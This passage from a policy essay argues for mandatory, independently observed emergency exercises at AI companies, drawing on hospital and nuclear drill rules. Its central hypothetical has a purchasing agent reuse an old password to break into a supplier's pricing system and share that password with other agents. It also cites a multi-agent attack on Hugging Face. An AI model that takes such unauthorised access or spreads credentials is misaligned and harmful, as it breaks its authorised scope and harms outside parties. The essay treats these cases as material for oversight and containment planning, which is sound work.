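| (i)(B) Real event | Skip the next main exercise | Postpone the next exercise by up to 90 days |
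| (ii) Additional exercise | Choose the type | Choose the type, but use a different hazard and include someone with authority to stop a model |
| (iii) Follow-up | Analyse and document the response, and revise the plan "as needed" | Finish the analysis within 30 days. Give every correction an owner and a deadline, and repeat any part that failed within 90 days |

Most of the changes respond to weaknesses in the hospital rule. Spacing out the exercises prevents the long gaps that a hospital can create by moving its dates. Hospital inspectors have to rely on the hospital's own account of an exercise, so the AI version has an evaluator watch it instead. The repeat test is included because a hospital can change its plan without changing what its staff do.

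A rule for AI companies would need to mention internal models explicitly. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes events during red-teaming and other structured testing from its definition of an incident, which could leave it unclear whether an agent's escape from a test counts as one.

### An agent outside its authorised scope

Suppose a company sells an agent that buys supplies for other businesses. For the exercise, the company sets up an isolated copy of its systems, with an imaginary supplier and imaginary customers. At 02:10 on a Sunday, one customer's agent, which has been told to cut costs, finds a password in an old file. It uses the password to enter the supplier's private pricing system, then shares the password with agents working for other customers.

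The company's participants are the on-call engineer, the monitoring and security teams, a researcher who knows the model, a lawyer and an executive. A real customer and the cloud provider also take part, and a government official receives the notifications. The evaluator plays the supplier. The company has told the response team which week to expect an exercise, but nobody on the team knows the scenario in advance.

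The team starts with an ambiguous alert at 02:20 and has to make four decisions:

- **Is this an incident?** The agent is pursuing the goal it was given, by means that nobody authorised. It is not obvious that this would count under the AI Kill Switch Act, which describes loss of control mainly as pursuing an unintended goal. The company's plan needs a clearer trigger.
- **Who can stop the agents, and how many?** The team could block one password, pause one customer's agents or shut down the model for everyone. ITPro quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raises similar questions about government shutdown orders: who gives them, what they cover and when they are justified.
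- **Whom should the company tell?** The supplier can change the password, so it needs to know quickly, even if the company does not yet understand what happened.
- **When can the agents restart?** Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. OpenAI had this problem when it resumed its tests in July.

Under the hospital rule, an emergency plan must include "delegations of authority and succession plans". An AI company needs them too, because the person in charge may be unreachable in an emergency. An exercise can test this by having the evaluator announce at 03:10 that the executive's phone is off. If nobody else may pause the AI agents, the team has found a serious fault that would be easy to miss in a written plan.

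The evaluator records the times:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The agent first uses the password |
| 03:05 | The engineer recognises an incident |
| 03:50 | A deputy orders a pause for one customer's agents |
| 04:25 | The evaluator points out that agents at two other customers are still active |
| 05:00 | The team confirms that every agent has stopped and that the password no longer works |
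| 06:30 | The company reaches someone at the supplier who can act |

Detection took 55 minutes from the agent's first unauthorised action. Containment took another hour and 55 minutes, and notification came three hours and 25 minutes after detection. If the company had counted containment as complete at the first pause order, it would have reported 45 minutes, even though agents were still using the password. Testing a single agent would also have missed this fault. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents communicated with each other and about 700 took part, according to the METR investigation cited by Homeland Security Newswire.

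The company would keep the scenario, the times, the reasons for each decision, the evaluator's own notes and a list of corrections. One correction might be for the head of engineering to build, within 60 days, a single command that pauses every agent with access to a given password. The evaluator would then repeat the shutdown and record the new time. By contrast, a hospital could satisfy its own rule just by writing that it had "reviewed shutdown procedures".

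The hypothetical clause sets no time limits, because nobody knows yet what a good time would be and because a company that feared failing might lobby for an easy scenario. After a few years of results, a regulator could set limits for the simplest tasks, such as reaching an outside victim.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that a former OpenAI safety employee blames current risks on the lack of a safety culture like the one the aviation and nuclear industries learned through experience. Nuclear power plants face stricter exercise rules than hospitals. American plants have long had to hold a large exercise every two years with state and local authorities. Evaluators from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission watch the plant's staff, while FEMA evaluates the outside authorities. Both judge how well people perform, and the Commission can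 require another exercise if the first does not show that the plan works. A nuclear plant can therefore fail because its staff responded badly, which a hospital cannot. There are few enough AI companies for federal evaluators to watch them in the same way, but a fair grading scheme is much easier to write for reactors because they change slowly and their main hazards are well understood.

### The case for a mandate

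Several published proposals call for exercises. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set clear escalation protocols and test them in regular training exercises. *AI Security Priorities* calls for tabletop and operational exercises on scenarios such as model theft and compromised training systems. These would involve companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which examines emergency planning in China, proposes regular tabletop simulations with AI companies, computing providers and government agencies. None of these proposals appears to include a legal duty to hold exercises at a fixed frequency, so a hospital-style mandate would go further.

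Other groups have criticised the lack of emergency planning in current law but have not specifically proposed exercises. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, says that California's SB 53 has no emergency response mechanism and no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. In its later blueprint, ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold developers' safety frameworks to minimum standards. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, likewise writes that "reporting is not response".

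The best argument for compulsion is that a company does not suffer all the harm from a bad response. If it pauses its agents over a false alarm, it loses revenue and annoys its customers. If it hesitates and the alarm is real, much of the harm may fall on somebody like Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision. Companies are therefore likely to practise less than the outsiders at risk would want, even if their managers are conscientious. The nursing homes that ignored CMS's voluntary checklist had a similar choice, even though their own residents were at risk.

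Cost is a weak objection to requiring these exercises. If 50 people spend eight hours on an exercise at $300 an hour, their time costs $120,000. Even if the true figure were ten times that, six exercises over three years would cost $7.2 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, so the exercises would cost it less than 1 percent of that. Companies may find it harder to spare the time of a few senior engineers than the money.

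### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the standard and stop competing to exceed it. He was discussing the shutdown bill, but the hospital rule gives his argument some support, since a hospital can comply by running a drill that teaches its staff nothing.

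An observed exercise makes this harder, because somebody outside the company sees whether the agents stopped. Publishing the times might encourage companies to compete, but it would also encourage them to rehearse for the test, so the evaluator would have to keep changing the scenario. Thierer's warning applies best to a mandate that checks only the paperwork, as the hospital one does.

Lawyers would also object that an attacker could learn from a candid report where the company is weak, and that after a real incident a plaintiff could use the report as evidence that the company knew about the fault. Savoia and colleagues suspected that a similar fear explained some weak after-action reports in public health, and an AI company would have at least as much reason to be careful.

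Confidentiality would solve part of the problem. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws, and a rule on exercises could do the same. To encourage candour, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* also favours blameless reviews, which look for causes without punishing the people involved. Neither measure would necessarily keep an exercise report out of court. Congress could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving them free to prove the same fault in other ways. This protection should not cover a company that found a fault and ignored it, or companies could use reports to avoid blame.

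A company could still inform the public by publishing the general lessons from its exercises and leaving out the technical details. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is an after-action report on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing an AI crisis. It is only a partial precedent, because that exercise did not expose any company's systems.

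Another objection is that scenarios would be out of date within months. This is a good reason to leave them out of the regulation and let evaluators draw them from recent incidents. The basic decisions, such as who can stop a model, change more slowly than the technology. However, Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen too fast for people to make decisions. For those, a company would have to test its automatic cut-offs, because a meeting of executives would achieve little.

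It may also be hard to find evaluators. Only five or six would be needed, but they would have to understand both frontier models and emergency management, and CAISI and the companies would want to hire the same people. Mixed teams would help, because a former emergency manager could notice that nobody knows who is in charge while an engineer checks that the shutdown worked. Observing only the main exercise would halve the work. If there were still too few evaluators, the regulator should start with the largest companies, because a quick look at all 12 would have much the same weakness as a hospital inspection.

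Exercises could instead remain voluntary. OpenAI says it already holds them, and companies have voluntarily joined the government's tabletop exercises. Managers may also speak more freely when no regulator is watching, and a company can change a bad format without waiting for a new rule. But the organisers of a voluntary exercise can avoid questions that would embarrass them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the exercise led to any corrections. A company under commercial pressure can also postpone it indefinitely.

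A trial could test both sides' claims before Congress decided on a permanent duty. Two or three companies could agree to the hypothetical clause for two years as a condition of federal contracts, with protected reports and an outside evaluator. If they became faster at containing incidents and giving notice in unfamiliar scenarios, the case for a mandate would be stronger. If they only became better at describing their exercises, the result would support Thierer's argument.
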